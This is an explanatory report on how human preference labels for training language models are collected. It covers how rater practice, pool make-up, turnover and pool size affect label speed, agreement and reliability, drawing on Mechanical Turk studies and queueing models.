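# How rater experience, pool make-up and drift affect crowdsourced human preference labels

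## How preference labels are collected and what counts as quality

A preference label records which of two or more answers from a language model a person judged better. Developers of AI assistants collect these labels in bulk and train their models towards the answers people choose, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater is the person who judges the answers (many papers write worker, annotator or labeller). The requester is the company or researcher who posts the task, sets the rules and pays.

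Many raters are recruited through crowdsourcing, which Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018) define in *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* as giving work to a crowd through an open call. They note that people in such a crowd typically have unknown and very diverse abilities, interests and aims. Two pools of raters can therefore label the same answers differently, and a single pool can change as its members gain practice, leave or shift their standards. Measuring such changes requires knowing how labels are collected and what makes a label good or bad.

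### From a prompt to a trained model

Training begins with a base model, a network that has learned to continue text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model does not follow instructions. Developers therefore train it on examples of instructions with good answers before they collect preference labels. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, human annotators wrote roughly 13,000 of these examples.

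In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert asks two models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in even rhyming couplets, and the other is looser and plays on the fish's three-second memory. In real data collection, both poems would usually come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because labels on that model's own kind of output are more useful for training it. A rater reads both poems and picks one.

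Interfaces and rating scales vary. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, in which the rater converses with the model and chooses between two replies. When raters choose at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the chosen reply. Some requesters offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters who saw no difference still had to favor one reply. Training rarely uses the strength of the preference, because common practice is to first reduce each rating to one chosen and one rejected text.

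Requesters ask for a choice because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and because nobody can write down a formula for a good poem. The developer then fits a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score, to a large set of such choices. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

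P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The terms r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The chance that a rater picks A therefore depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives it 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

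For each label, the training program adjusts the reward model to raise the probability of the rater's choice. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the model gave A a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B, and the B label changes the scores more.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Raters do not need to see these answers. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, using methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), but they need the same labels.

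The formula puts all answers to a prompt on one scale, but human choices may not fit on one. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce the result, because A would have to score both above and below C. Lambert adds that preferences depend on framing and that they drift during and after labelling. The single score also reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, as well as the rater's culture and the labelling interface.

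### Where developers still use human labels

Language models can now judge preference pairs in place of human raters, which is called AI feedback. In one form of it, Constitutional AI, the model judges by a written set of principles. For tasks with a checkable result, such as a sum or a program with tests, developers can use code to assign the reward instead of relying on judgement. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that human data was the only way to get reliable feedback when RLHF began, and that synthetic data, which models produce, took over once GPT-4-class models existed because it is cheaper and quicker to collect.

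Human labels are still used in training. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, a paper from NVIDIA, name RLHF and RLVR as the main kinds of reinforcement learning used after pre-training. Their own method turns written feedback into yes-or-no judgements on points such as accuracy or code readability, and aims to combine the breadth of human preference with the precision of a rule. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) acknowledges that training has moved well beyond human feedback alone, but says that such feedback "continues to play a central role". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) goes further, saying that most providers depend heavily on RLHF, though with little transparency about the process. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, see a growing reliance on human feedback for many realistic language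 tasks because reliable automatic checks are hard to create for them.

A chapter summary from Manning, a technical publisher, describes human labels as high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels as the reverse. Hybrid pipelines therefore send hard or sensitive cases to people and use AI to label large volumes.

These descriptions of the field come from researchers and publishers, and none includes a count. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. One commercial sign of demand is the revenue of Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two models. Lambert reports that it reached about $100 million annualised in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to companies. But companies buy those tests to evaluate finished models, so the labels may not be used for training.

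### Who does the rating

Paid raters work under three broad arrangements. A micro-task market is an open website where many people do small tasks and are paid for each one. Daniel and colleagues describe this format as suited to fairly simple tasks that need many answers. Contracted raters do continuing work for a requester or vendor that recruits, screens and manages them. Expert raters have professional knowledge of the subject they judge, as when a physician compares two medical answers. The last two groups overlap because a vendor can put experts on contract. Both differ from the open market in pay, supervision and turnover.

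AI laboratories now tend to use specialised vendors such as Scale AI or Surge AI, which employ vetted experts, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Lambert describes a typical small contract of about $500,000. The buyer and vendor first agree on long written instructions, and labels then arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones, because the raters and instructions are still settling, and hopes that the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week.

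### How Mechanical Turk worked

The best-known micro-task market was Amazon Mechanical Turk. Amazon built it to help label product data on its own retail site and launched it in 2005, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. At its peak, it reportedly connected more than 500,000 workers with paid tasks, typically for a few cents each.

A requester posted Human Intelligence Tasks (HITs), each a single self-contained question with a price. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, a rater looked through the tasks open to them and accepted one, which started a timer with a limit set by the requester. If time ran out, the task went back to the market. After submission, the requester had 30 days to approve and pay for the work or reject it as wrong or careless. Amazon took no part in that decision. A rater who thought a rejection unfair could write to the requester. Raters could also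 return a task they could not finish, with no effect on their rating.

Requesters screened raters by approval rate, the share of a rater's submitted assignments that requesters had approved. Amazon's *Managing qualification types* gives a minimum of 95% as an example. The rate was weaker evidence of good work than it looks. Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*, a reference page for programmers, explains that the system showed 100% for anyone who had submitted fewer than 100 assignments, because a single rejection would otherwise change the rate by many points. A 95% rule on its own therefore admitted every newcomer, and requesters who wanted to exclude newcomers also had to require a minimum number of approved tasks. The system also approved any work that a requester had not acted on within 30 days, as Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm.

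Requesters could set other conditions, which Amazon called qualifications. One was location, based on the mailing address the rater had given. Another was a test that the requester wrote and the system could mark against an answer key. Amazon itself granted a Masters qualification, which raters could not apply for, using a statistical model that weighed approval rates, time on the marketplace and variety of work. A study that compares Masters with newcomers therefore mixes the effect of long practice with the effect of Amazon's selection.

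Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July 2026 and moved it into maintenance mode. PYMNTS's *Amazon Sunsets Crowd-Sourced Work Platform MTurk* (2026) reported that Amazon posted a notice on 25 August saying it would end the service altogether. The service ended on 30 September 2026, and Amazon gave requesters until 30 October to approve or reject pending work. The closure also removed Mechanical Turk raters from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, Amazon's tools for data labelling and human review.

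Researchers still use evidence from Mechanical Turk because little public evidence has replaced it. Any researcher could post tasks there, see which rater did each one, and follow the same raters over many assignments. Vendors' records are private, and their default contract terms often forbid buyers to publish the results. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with its full human preference data and the methods behind it; the largest recent releases are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets.

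Some of this evidence applies to preference labelling more readily than the rest. How quickly people take up a task, how they get used to an interface and how long they stay are relevant to any work made up of many small judgements, although pay and supervision will change the numbers. Findings about accuracy are harder to transfer because they come mostly from tasks such as tagging pictures or transcribing speech, where an answer can be wrong. Older studies are also better evidence about how people behave, because some of the later "human" data from the platform may be the output of a language model. TechRadar cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland in which 46% of workers had relied on AI systems while doing their tasks.

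### Response time

Response time is the time between when a requester posts a task and when a rater submits the answer. It consists of pick-up time, from posting to acceptance, and work time, from acceptance to submission. If a requester posts a comparison at 9:00 and a rater accepts it at 9:40 and submits it at 9:43, the response time is 43 minutes, including three minutes of work. Doubling the rater's speed would save a minute and a half, whereas the requester would save 35 minutes if a second rater were online and accepted the task at 9:05.

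On Mechanical Turk the timer started when a rater accepted a task, so waiting time was easy to separate from work time. Recorded work time was an upper limit on the time spent judging, since a rater could accept a task and do something else until the time limit ran out. Under a vendor contract, most of the waiting happens before the first label. Lambert writes that buyers have to book high-demand subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. A short work time can mean either a practised rater or a careless one, so speed is hard to interpret without a measure of quality.

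### Three measures of label quality

Daniel and colleagues define the quality of a crowdsourced task as the extent to which the output meets or exceeds the requester's expectations. This definition works for labeling a photograph of a cat, but not for choosing between the two goldfish poems, because the requester has no expectation about which will win and is asking raters for that reason.

Studies therefore use one of three narrower measures. The most common in crowdsourcing research is accuracy, the share of a rater's answers that match a reference answer. The next is agreement between raters who judge the same item, which Daniel and colleagues call consistency. The last is a rater's agreement with their own earlier answer when they see the same item again. Mechanical Turk had the first two built in. A requester could plant questions with known answers or compare each rater with the majority,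 and the system summarised the results for each rater, as Amazon's *GetRequesterWorkerStatistic* describes.

Accuracy is a poor measure of quality for preference labels. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the one beside it, and both may be right or both wrong. Some pairs can be checked objectively. One solution to an equation may be correct and the other false, or a program can test whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. The developer hardly needs a rater for these pairs. For the rest, a requester can have its own staff label a sample and score raters against those labels. This measures how well raters follow the staff's reading of the instructions, which is useful when raters are meant to apply set rules, such as rules about harmful requests. It does not measure what raters themselves prefer, and Lambert lists whether raters follow their instructions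 or their own values as an open question.

That leaves agreement, which is easy to compute and easy to misread. Suppose two raters judge the same pairs and give the same answer on 70% of them. Suppose also that the pairs are balanced, so that each rater picks A half the time and B half the time. Two people tossing coins would both say A on a quarter of the pairs and both say B on another quarter, and so agree on 50%. Chance-corrected agreement, of which Cohen's kappa is the usual version, takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible above chance:

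(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

The corrected figure depends heavily on how evenly raters choose between A and B. If A were always the newer model's answer and each rater chose it 80% of the time, raters choosing at random at that rate would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. The same 70% agreement would then give a corrected figure of only 0.06. Requesters can avoid this by showing the two answers in random order and recording the choice by position.

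What 0.4 says about error depends on an assumption that the figure itself cannot test. Assume first that every pair has a right answer, that each rater finds it with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent and symmetric, meaning that one rater's slip makes the other's no likelier and that both miss A as often as B. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.70

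The solution above one half is p ≈ 0.82, so each rater is right about 82% of the time, well above the 70% agreement rate.

The two raters might instead have different tastes. Suppose one likes neat rhymes and the other likes jokes, each applies that taste perfectly, and they happen to prefer the same answer on 70% of the pairs. Agreement is again 70% and the corrected figure is again 0.4, but neither rater has made an error. Real raters will fall somewhere between these cases, and the 70% alone isn't enough to tell where. High agreement doesn't guarantee good labels either. Two raters who always choose the longer answer agree perfectly, and the calculation above would put both their error rates at zero.

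Showing raters the same pairs again can help separate random slips from settled differences of taste. If the disagreements were random slips, each rater would also match their own earlier answers only 70% of the time, whereas raters with settled tastes would match them every time. A rater who repeats a mistake or remembers the item also scores 100%, so the test detects slips but not fixed biases. None of this information reaches the reward model. If 70% of the labels on a pair favour A, the Bradley-Terry formula fits a lead of about 0.85 points for A, whether the other 30% were slips or the considered view of a minority.

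## What practice does to a rater's speed and accuracy

People who repeat a task get faster at it, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Psychologists describe the pattern with the power law of practice, which gives the time a person needs for the nth repetition of a task:

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

T(1) is the time for the first repetition, and b sets how steeply the time falls. With b = 0.2, a rater who needs 120 seconds for the first comparison takes about 76 seconds for the tenth, 48 for the hundredth and 30 for the thousandth. Each doubling of experience cuts the time by 13% but takes twice as many comparisons as the one before, so this rater saves 44 seconds over the first ten comparisons and another 46 over the next 990.

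Turnover increases total rating time because raters speed up with practice. At these speeds, one rater needs about 98 minutes for 100 comparisons. If ten newcomers split the same work evenly, they need about 149 minutes in total, even if they judge just as well. Under piece rates, the raters bear the cost of the extra time, because a newcomer earns less per hour than a veteran at the same price per task.

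The law covers work time only. It leaves open whether the hundredth judgement is any better than the first.

### Accuracy over months of the same task

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied this question in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, using about nine million annotations that Mechanical Turk raters made for Visual Genome, a large collection of labelled pictures. The annotations came from three tasks. In the first, which ran for nine months, raters marked regions of a picture and described each in a short phrase. The other two ran for three months each. In one, raters wrote questions about a picture, with the answers. In the other, they checked 50 of these question-answer pairs at a time and voted on whether each was relevant and correct.

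A description or question-answer pair counted as correct if most of the raters who checked it voted it true. A checker's vote counted as correct if it matched the majority of three. To test the majority vote, the researchers judged a sample of 1,000 items themselves and agreed with the majority on 98.2% of them. When new raters voted on 15,000 items six months later, they reached the same majority decision 99.3% of the time.

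| Task | Annotations | Raters | Raters with at least 100 tasks | Their accuracy at the start | Their accuracy at the end | Work done by the busiest 20% of all raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures | 5.4 million | 2,674 | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 91.8% |
| Writing questions and answers | 0.8 million | 2,179 | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 90.9% |
| Checking questions and answers | 2.5 to 2.7 million | 3,913 | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 88.9% |

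Average accuracy fell by about one point in two tasks and rose by about one point in the third. Individual raters' accuracy changed by a little over three points on average in every task, ignoring direction, so gains and losses mostly cancelled out. The busiest 1% of the describers completed an average of 5,455 tasks each, which Hata and colleagues estimated as 45 eight-hour days of work. They found no build-up of fatigue or lasting improvement over these periods.

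Raters did get faster. The average time to check one question-answer pair fell by about a quarter, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4, following the shape of the power law. The researchers timed only the checking task, though they expected similar gains in the other two. If a rater made this gain over 181 tasks, the median for the long-serving checkers, b would be about 0.05. That gives a much flatter curve than the 0.2 in the example above, probably because a quick yes-or-no check of a picture leaves little room to get faster.

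The raters' wording also became less varied. Hata and colleagues measured the share of distinct two-word sequences across consecutive tasks. It fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in the descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% in the questions. For most raters this meant losing two or three distinct word pairs per task. But about 7% of the describers and 2% of the question writers settled on stock sentences that fit almost any picture. Those sentences were true, so accuracy stayed high while the descriptions became less useful.

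A preference rater can settle on a stock rule in the same way, such as always choosing the answer with more bullet points. This would do more damage than a dull caption, which is still correct, because the rule would decide which answer wins. Without a reference answer, the problem would not show up in any accuracy score.

### What raters do when the pass mark rises

Raters' accuracy may stay steady because they work at their natural level, or because they do just enough to get paid (satisficing) and the requester's demands don't change. To test which explanation was right, Hata and colleagues had 1,134 Mechanical Turk raters answer a total of 676,628 yes-or-no questions about whether a phrase correctly described part of a picture.

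Each task contained 58 questions, including three test questions with answers known in advance. A rater's score was the share of their last 30 test questions that they had answered correctly. The researchers randomly gave some raters a pass mark of 96%, which allowed one mistake in 30, and others a pass mark of 70%, which allowed eight. Within each group, some raters could see their score and the pass mark, while the rest learned only whether the requester had accepted their work. Raters below the pass mark still got paid for any task in which they answered all three test questions correctly.

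Raters with a 96% pass mark averaged 95.2% if they could see their score and 94.2% if they could not. With a 70% pass mark, the averages were 93.6% and 93.3%. The differences were not statistically significant. Raters who knew they could get a quarter of the questions wrong and still be paid did not let their accuracy drop that far.

The pass mark changed which raters stayed. Of the 267 raters who faced the high mark and could see their score, 200 stopped working once their score dropped below 96%. When the mark was low and scores were visible, almost all raters kept working after a period of poor scores, and many brought their scores back above 96%.

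The known questions were very easy. One of them paired the phrase "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. When a rater already gets 95% of such questions right, extra effort can hardly raise their accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that raters don't slack off when they can than that they won't try harder when they have to. Choosing between two good answers leaves far more room for raters to slack off or try harder.

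### How soon a rater's level shows

If raters barely change, a requester should be able to judge them early. Hata and colleagues tried to predict how accurate question writers with at least 200 completed tasks would be over the last tenth of their work. Guessing the pool average of 87.8% for everyone gave an average error of 6.9 points. Using each writer's own average from the first five tasks reduced the error to 3.4 points.

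Each of the five tasks contained 14 question-answer pairs, so the prediction rested on 70 items, all of which other raters had checked. Chance still makes an average over 70 items unreliable. If a rater's true accuracy were 88% throughout and each item were an independent draw, the average over the first 70 items and the average over the last 280 would typically differ by about 3.5 points. The reported error is therefore about what one would expect from raters whose accuracy did not change.

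Some change becomes visible when raters are observed for longer. After 200 tasks, a rater's plain average still missed by 3.0 points, although chance should by then account for less than two. A curve that allowed for an early rise and then a plateau did worse than the plain average after five tasks, with an error of 3.7 points, but missed by only 1.4 points after 200. The 1.4 figure is probably too low, because for raters who stopped soon after their 200th task, the first 200 tasks include much of the last tenth, so the curve was partly predicting work it had already been fitted to. Still, the researchers chose this shape because many raters showed a brief learning period over their first few tasks.

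In *Analyzing Crowd Workers' Learning Behavior to Obtain More Reliable Labels*, Räbiger (2018) studied that early period with 44 students in Turkey and Germany, who labelled tweets about a US presidential debate. They decided whether each tweet was relevant, whether it was factual and, if it wasn't factual, whether it was positive or negative. Labelling time levelled off after about 20 tweets for students given 50, and after about 40 for students given 150.

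The effect of set length is odd, since both groups were doing the same work. Räbiger suspects that the progress bar was the cause, because it moved 2% with every tweet in the short sets and may have encouraged closer attention. The method may also contribute, because Räbiger compared each group's first tweets with its last. In a set of 50, those two stretches overlap once each is longer than 25 tweets, which reduces any difference between them. The figures of 20 and 40 are best read as rough estimates of the learning period on a simple labelling task.

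Räbiger had no correct answers to score the labels against, as is common in preference work, so the thesis tests how well a simple program could predict a student's labels from a sample of their other labels. The program gave each tweet the label of the most similar tweets in the sample. At both universities, samples from the end of the session gave better predictions than samples from the learning period, which means the students had become more consistent. The test cannot show whether they had become more accurate, because a student who consistently mistook sarcasm for praise would also be easy to predict.

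Hata and colleagues suggest that requesters can identify good raters early and then check them less often. That advice suits tasks like theirs, but several features of the study limit how far it applies to preference labels. Most people would agree on the right answer to most of the items. The reference was a majority vote, so a shift shared by all raters would not have changed their agreement with it. The study included only raters who lived in the United States and had an approval rate of at least 95%, and its data covered only months.

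The most serious limit is that the trends come only from raters who completed at least 100 tasks. This excluded three quarters of the describers and about 95% of the raters in the other two tasks. Those who left early supplied about 30% of the questions and a third of the checks. They may have been getting worse, or may never have learned the task. A preference project with high turnover would depend on such raters much more than the averages in the table do.

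### Learning and selection

The departures in the pass-mark experiment point to a problem for anyone who tracks the quality of a pool. Suppose one group of raters is right 80% of the time and another 90%, and each supplies half the labels. The accuracy of the pool is 85%. Now the weaker group loses interest and its share of the labels falls to 20%:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 90% = 88%

The pool's accuracy has risen three points, although no rater in it has improved. This is a selection effect, a change in the average caused by a change in who does the work. The pool would also have reached 88% if both groups had kept their shares and each had become three points more accurate, but that would be a learning effect, a change within the raters.

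Selection can also hide a decline. If the weaker group's share falls to 20% while both groups become one point less accurate, the pool still rises, from 85% to 87%. A requester who knows which rater supplied each label can split the change into two parts:

change in pool accuracy = Σ (average share × change in accuracy) + Σ (average accuracy × change in share)

The sums run over groups or individual raters, and each average is over the two dates. The first sum is the learning effect, here −1 point, and the second is the selection effect, here +3 points. If raters are learning, the requester gains by keeping them, but if the weak ones are leaving, the requester could have had the same gain sooner by screening.

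The same ambiguity affects comparisons between busy and occasional raters. In *Human-powered Sorts and Joins*, Marcus, Wu and colleagues (2011) asked Mechanical Turk raters whether two photographs showed the same celebrity, then compared each rater's accuracy with the number of tasks they had done. Busier raters were slightly more accurate, but the number of tasks explained less than 3% of the variation in accuracy. Practice could have produced that small advantage, and so could the early departure of poor raters. Marcus and colleagues were worried that bored raters would become careless. Their result offers some reassurance, but a rater's accuracy would have barely fallen if they had begun to miss matches. Only 30 of the 900 pairs matched, so a rater who always answered "no" would have been right 97% of the time.

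In a study of COVID-19 misinformation, the pool of raters changed for the worse. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?*, posted the same task on Mechanical Turk in May, June, July and August 2020. Each rater judged the truthfulness of eight statements on a six-level scale, using a search engine that the researchers provided, and had to give a web source and a written reason for each verdict. The mean time per statement fell from 222 seconds in the first batch to 168, 182 and 140 in the next three. Agreement with professional fact-checkers was clearly better in the first two batches than in the last two.

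Later batches of raters worked faster and less carefully, but practice on this task cannot explain the change. Each batch consisted of 100 new raters, because the researchers barred anyone who had taken part before. Either different kinds of people took up the task in later months, or newcomers approached it differently.

Random answering accounts for much of the decline. Roitero and colleagues examined 24 statements that raters misjudged in every batch. They counted an answer as noise if its web source was unrelated to the statement and its written reason explained nothing. Noise made up about 15% of the answers to these statements in the first batch, 20% in the second, 51% in the third and 75% in the fourth.

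Roitero and colleagues also invited earlier participants back. Twenty-nine returned in June, 42 in July and 71 in August. They spent 190, 199 and 213 seconds per statement, respectively, longer than each month's newcomers, and were at least as accurate in nearly every comparison. The researchers conclude that the returning raters had learned from experience.

Selection could explain the result just as well, because people who answer at random to collect a payment may be less likely to accept an invitation to do careful work again. The researchers compared returning raters with newcomers rather than with the returning raters' own first attempts, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of practice from that of selection. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) also reports improvement with experience, but that thesis includes the same study, so it adds no independent support.

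In the vendor contract Lambert describes, the buyer expects later weekly batches to be better than early ones. Any improvement could come from raters learning, the vendor replacing weak raters, or the buyer clarifying the instructions. Telling these causes apart requires records that follow each rater from week to week.

### Whether faster work is worse work

Across the four COVID-19 batches, quality was lower when raters spent less time, but within a session, quality did not fall as raters sped up. In the first batch, the mean time fell from 299 seconds on the first statement to 180 on the eighth, and the number of searches per rater fell from 3.5 to 2.3. A score measuring how closely raters matched the experts' verdicts was 0.63 on the first statement and 0.655 on the last, and it fluctuated in between.

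This decline fits the power law fairly well. A curve through the first and last times has b of about 0.24 and gives 213 seconds for the fourth statement, where the observed mean was 216. Raters checking a claim on the web have to learn a search tool and a form, so they have more room to speed up than raters checking a picture. The eight statements also cover the steepest part of the curve.

Studies that compare different raters usually find that slower raters are more accurate. In *An experimental characterization of workers' behavior and accuracy in crowdsourced tasks*, Christoforou, Fernández Anta and Sánchez (2021) showed Mechanical Turk raters four diagrams of red and black dots. One group of 100 raters said which colour was more common, a second said whether they agreed with a stated majority, and a third counted all the dots. There were no quality checks. The correlation between a rater's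 total time and accuracy was 0.23 in the first task, 0.50 in the second and 0.39 in the third.

In the second task, about 60% of the raters who got two diagrams right had finished all four within a minute, compared with 10% of those who got three or four right. The colour task was easier to guess. A quarter of the raters with perfect scores had answered all four questions within 30 seconds, and the researchers conclude that some fast raters were lucky. A preference label is also a choice between two options, so a rater who guesses will match any reference label about half the time.

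The relation between work time and performance is less regular elsewhere. *Precision Telemedicine through Crowdsourced Machine Learning* covers raters who watched videos for behaviour linked to autism. Among those hired through Microworkers, another micro-task market, the correlation was 0.36 overall, 0.33 in Bangladesh, and a statistically insignificant 0.19 in both Kenya and the Philippines. The overall figure is higher than any of the three, so part of it probably reflects differences between the countries. The researchers left out times from Mechanical Turk, some of which ran to several hours. They did so because raters there often kept tasks open longer than they needed for fear of seeming too quick, which makes a long work time poor evidence of care.

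These findings are compatible. A careful rater might start at 120 seconds per pair and speed up to 60, while remaining right 90% of the time. A careless rater might take 20 seconds and be right 60% of the time. In their combined records, slower labels are more accurate, even though the careful rater lost no accuracy by speeding up. A requester who saw only those records might order everyone to slow down and end up paying more for the same labels. A minimum time based on newcomers' speed could be worse still, because it would reject the work of practised raters.

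Practice can save only so much time on preference labels. At 250 words a minute, reading two 300-word answers takes almost two and a half minutes. A practised rater can spend less time using the interface, recalling the instructions and making the decision, but still has to read both answers. If a rater's times fall far below what the reading requires, skimming is a more likely explanation than skill. Skimming may not reduce label quality when one answer is obviously bad, but it will when the difference is a single false sentence.

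### Practice without feedback

Practice improves judgement when people can see their mistakes, but a preference rater chooses an answer and moves on to the next pair without feedback. Although raters can still get quicker and more consistent, as Räbiger's students did, they need information that the task itself does not supply to become calibrated, meaning that their standard closely matches the one the requester wants applied.

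Suppose the instructions rank factual accuracy above style, but a rater misreads them and ranks style above accuracy. In 80% of the pairs, the more accurate answer is also better written, so the misreading leads to the wrong choice only in the other 20%. As a beginner, the rater also clicks the wrong button or misses something on 10% of the pairs in each group.

This beginner's labels match those of the requester's own staff 74% of the time. The beginner gets 90% of the harmless pairs right but only 10% of the conflicting ones, where only a slip produces the correct label. Practice eliminates the slips, which raises accuracy to 80% and the rater's agreement with their own earlier labels from 82% to 100%. The rater is now wrong on every conflicting pair, and more practice cannot raise accuracy further because nothing in the work reveals the misreading.

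The pass-mark experiment by Hata and colleagues also tested the simplest kind of feedback, a running score. Raters who could see their score did slightly better than those who could not, by 1.0 point under the high pass mark and 0.3 under the low one, but neither the pass mark nor the score's visibility had a statistically significant effect on performance. The score did affect whether raters stayed. It was based on questions with obvious answers and gave no reasons, so raters could learn from it that they were making mistakes but not how to judge a difficult item.

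Fuller feedback may help more. Hata and colleagues cite Dow and colleagues (2012) as evidence that crowd workers perform better when they receive outside feedback or review their own earlier work. An explanation such as "the second answer reads better, but its date is wrong" would show the rater in the example what they had misread. Hata and colleagues also call for more direct ways to train weak raters, because keeping raters longer increased the amount of work but not its quality.

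Räbiger concludes from the tweets that requesters should train raters properly before the real labelling starts. If the learning period lasts a few dozen items, a requester could use those items as practice and discard the labels. Raters would make most of their early speed gain during this practice, even if nobody marked their answers. Adding an explained answer to each pair would also expose misread instructions before they affect thousands of labels.

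Such training makes sense only if the requester has a standard to teach. If the aim is to learn which of two poems people like better, correcting raters' choices would teach them to predict the requester's taste. The labels would then agree more closely but contain less information about the raters' own preferences.

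## How pool size affects response time and reliability

Practice shortens only the time a rater spends working on a task. On an open market, most of the response time is usually the wait before a rater picks the task up. *CLAMShell* (Haas, Wang and colleagues, 2015) examined a project in which Mechanical Turk raters labelled abstracts of medical papers in about 60,000 tasks. The median wait was 36 minutes, and the median work time was 4 minutes. To shorten the wait, a requester needs more raters or raters who are already on standby.

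### Why more raters shorten the wait

Gao and Parameswaran (2014), in *Finish Them!*, use a model that splits pick-up into two parts. Raters arrive at the market at a rate that rises and falls over the week, and each one has some chance of choosing the requester's task over everything else on offer:

pick-up rate = arrivals per hour × chance that an arriving rater takes the task

If 600 raters arrive in an hour and 1% of them take the task, six raters start it each hour, and the first starts after ten minutes on average. Doubling the number of raters would halve that wait, provided the newcomers are equally likely to take the task. It would not shorten the work itself, because each rater still has to read both answers alone.

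A requester can also raise the second factor. Gao and Parameswaran adjusted the price as a deadline approached, which cost up to 30% less than an earlier method that fixed one price at the start. Clear instructions may help too. *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics* (Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2017) analysed 27 million tasks done by more than 70,000 raters on an unnamed commercial marketplace between 2012 and 2016. Tasks with a prominent worked example had a median pick-up time of 23 minutes, compared with 105 minutes for tasks without one. The researchers had no data on pay, so the difference may have arisen because requesters who wrote examples also paid better.

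The same records show that a market can do far more work without many more raters. From 2015 onwards, requesters posted about 30,000 tasks on a median day and more than 900,000 on the busiest, yet the number of raters active each week changed little. The busiest 10% of raters did most of the extra work, and raters picked up tasks faster when the market was busy. Jain and colleagues suggest that plentiful work either drew raters in or kept them on the site for longer. Faster labels therefore don't necessarily mean that more people are supplying them.

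### Raters on call as a queue

A requester who cannot wait for raters to turn up can pay some to stand by. Bernstein, Karger and Miller (2012), in *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing*, analyse a system in which raters accept a task in advance, keep the browser window open and do other things until an alert calls them back. The requester has to decide how many to keep on call. Telephone engineers face the same problem when they choose how many lines to install, and their solution, Erlang's loss formula or Erlang B, gives the chance that a new task finds nobody free:

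P(no rater free) = (a^c / c!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^c/c!)

Here c is the number of raters and a is the load, which is the number of tasks that arrive per minute multiplied by the minutes each one occupies a rater. If ten tasks arrive each minute and each takes one minute, the load is 10. At that load, with 10 raters on call, about 21% of tasks arrive when no rater is free. That share falls to 3.7% with 15 raters and 0.2% with 20.

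Ten raters are too few, even though the work adds up to exactly ten people's time, because tasks arrive unevenly. Several may come within a second and then none for a while. Extra raters can handle these bursts but spend more time idle. On average, about 2 raters have nothing to do in a pool of 10, 5 in a pool of 15, and 10 in a pool of 20. Earlier experiments had found that raters would stand by for half a cent a minute, so ten idle raters would cost $3 an hour. Haas and colleagues paid five cents a minute, which would make it $30.

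The formula applies to tasks that go elsewhere when no rater is free. If tasks waited in line instead, the backlog for ten raters facing a load of 10 would keep growing.

Bernstein and colleagues apply the formula slightly differently because, in their system, a rater who leaves the on-call pool for a task does not return and the requester recruits a replacement. The place in the pool is empty only until the replacement arrives, which took about six seconds on Mechanical Turk. At ten tasks a minute, the load is then 1 rather than 10, and five waiting raters keep misses down to 0.3%. This works only while the market can supply new raters, and Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that the supply is limited. A vendor with a fixed staff gets a rater back only when the task is done, so the first calculation suits it better.

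Large pools are also more efficient than small ones. Suppose two requesters each have a load of 10 and keep 15 raters on call, and each misses 3.7% of tasks. If they share all 30 raters, the combined load is 20 and the share of missed tasks falls to 0.8%, because their rushes rarely coincide. A marketplace or vendor that serves many buyers can therefore offer quick pick-up with fewer idle raters than any buyer could alone.

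Bernstein and colleagues also tested how quickly raters on call could start. Fifty Mechanical Turk raters played 373 rounds of a game that involved clicking on a picture of a mole. When the alert went out as the mole appeared, raters took a median of 1.36 seconds to move the mouse towards it. When the researchers called raters back before the mole appeared, the median fell to 0.50 seconds. Raters may respond more slowly to duller work, since the game was fun. In the earlier experiments, 10% to 20% of raters on call never responded.

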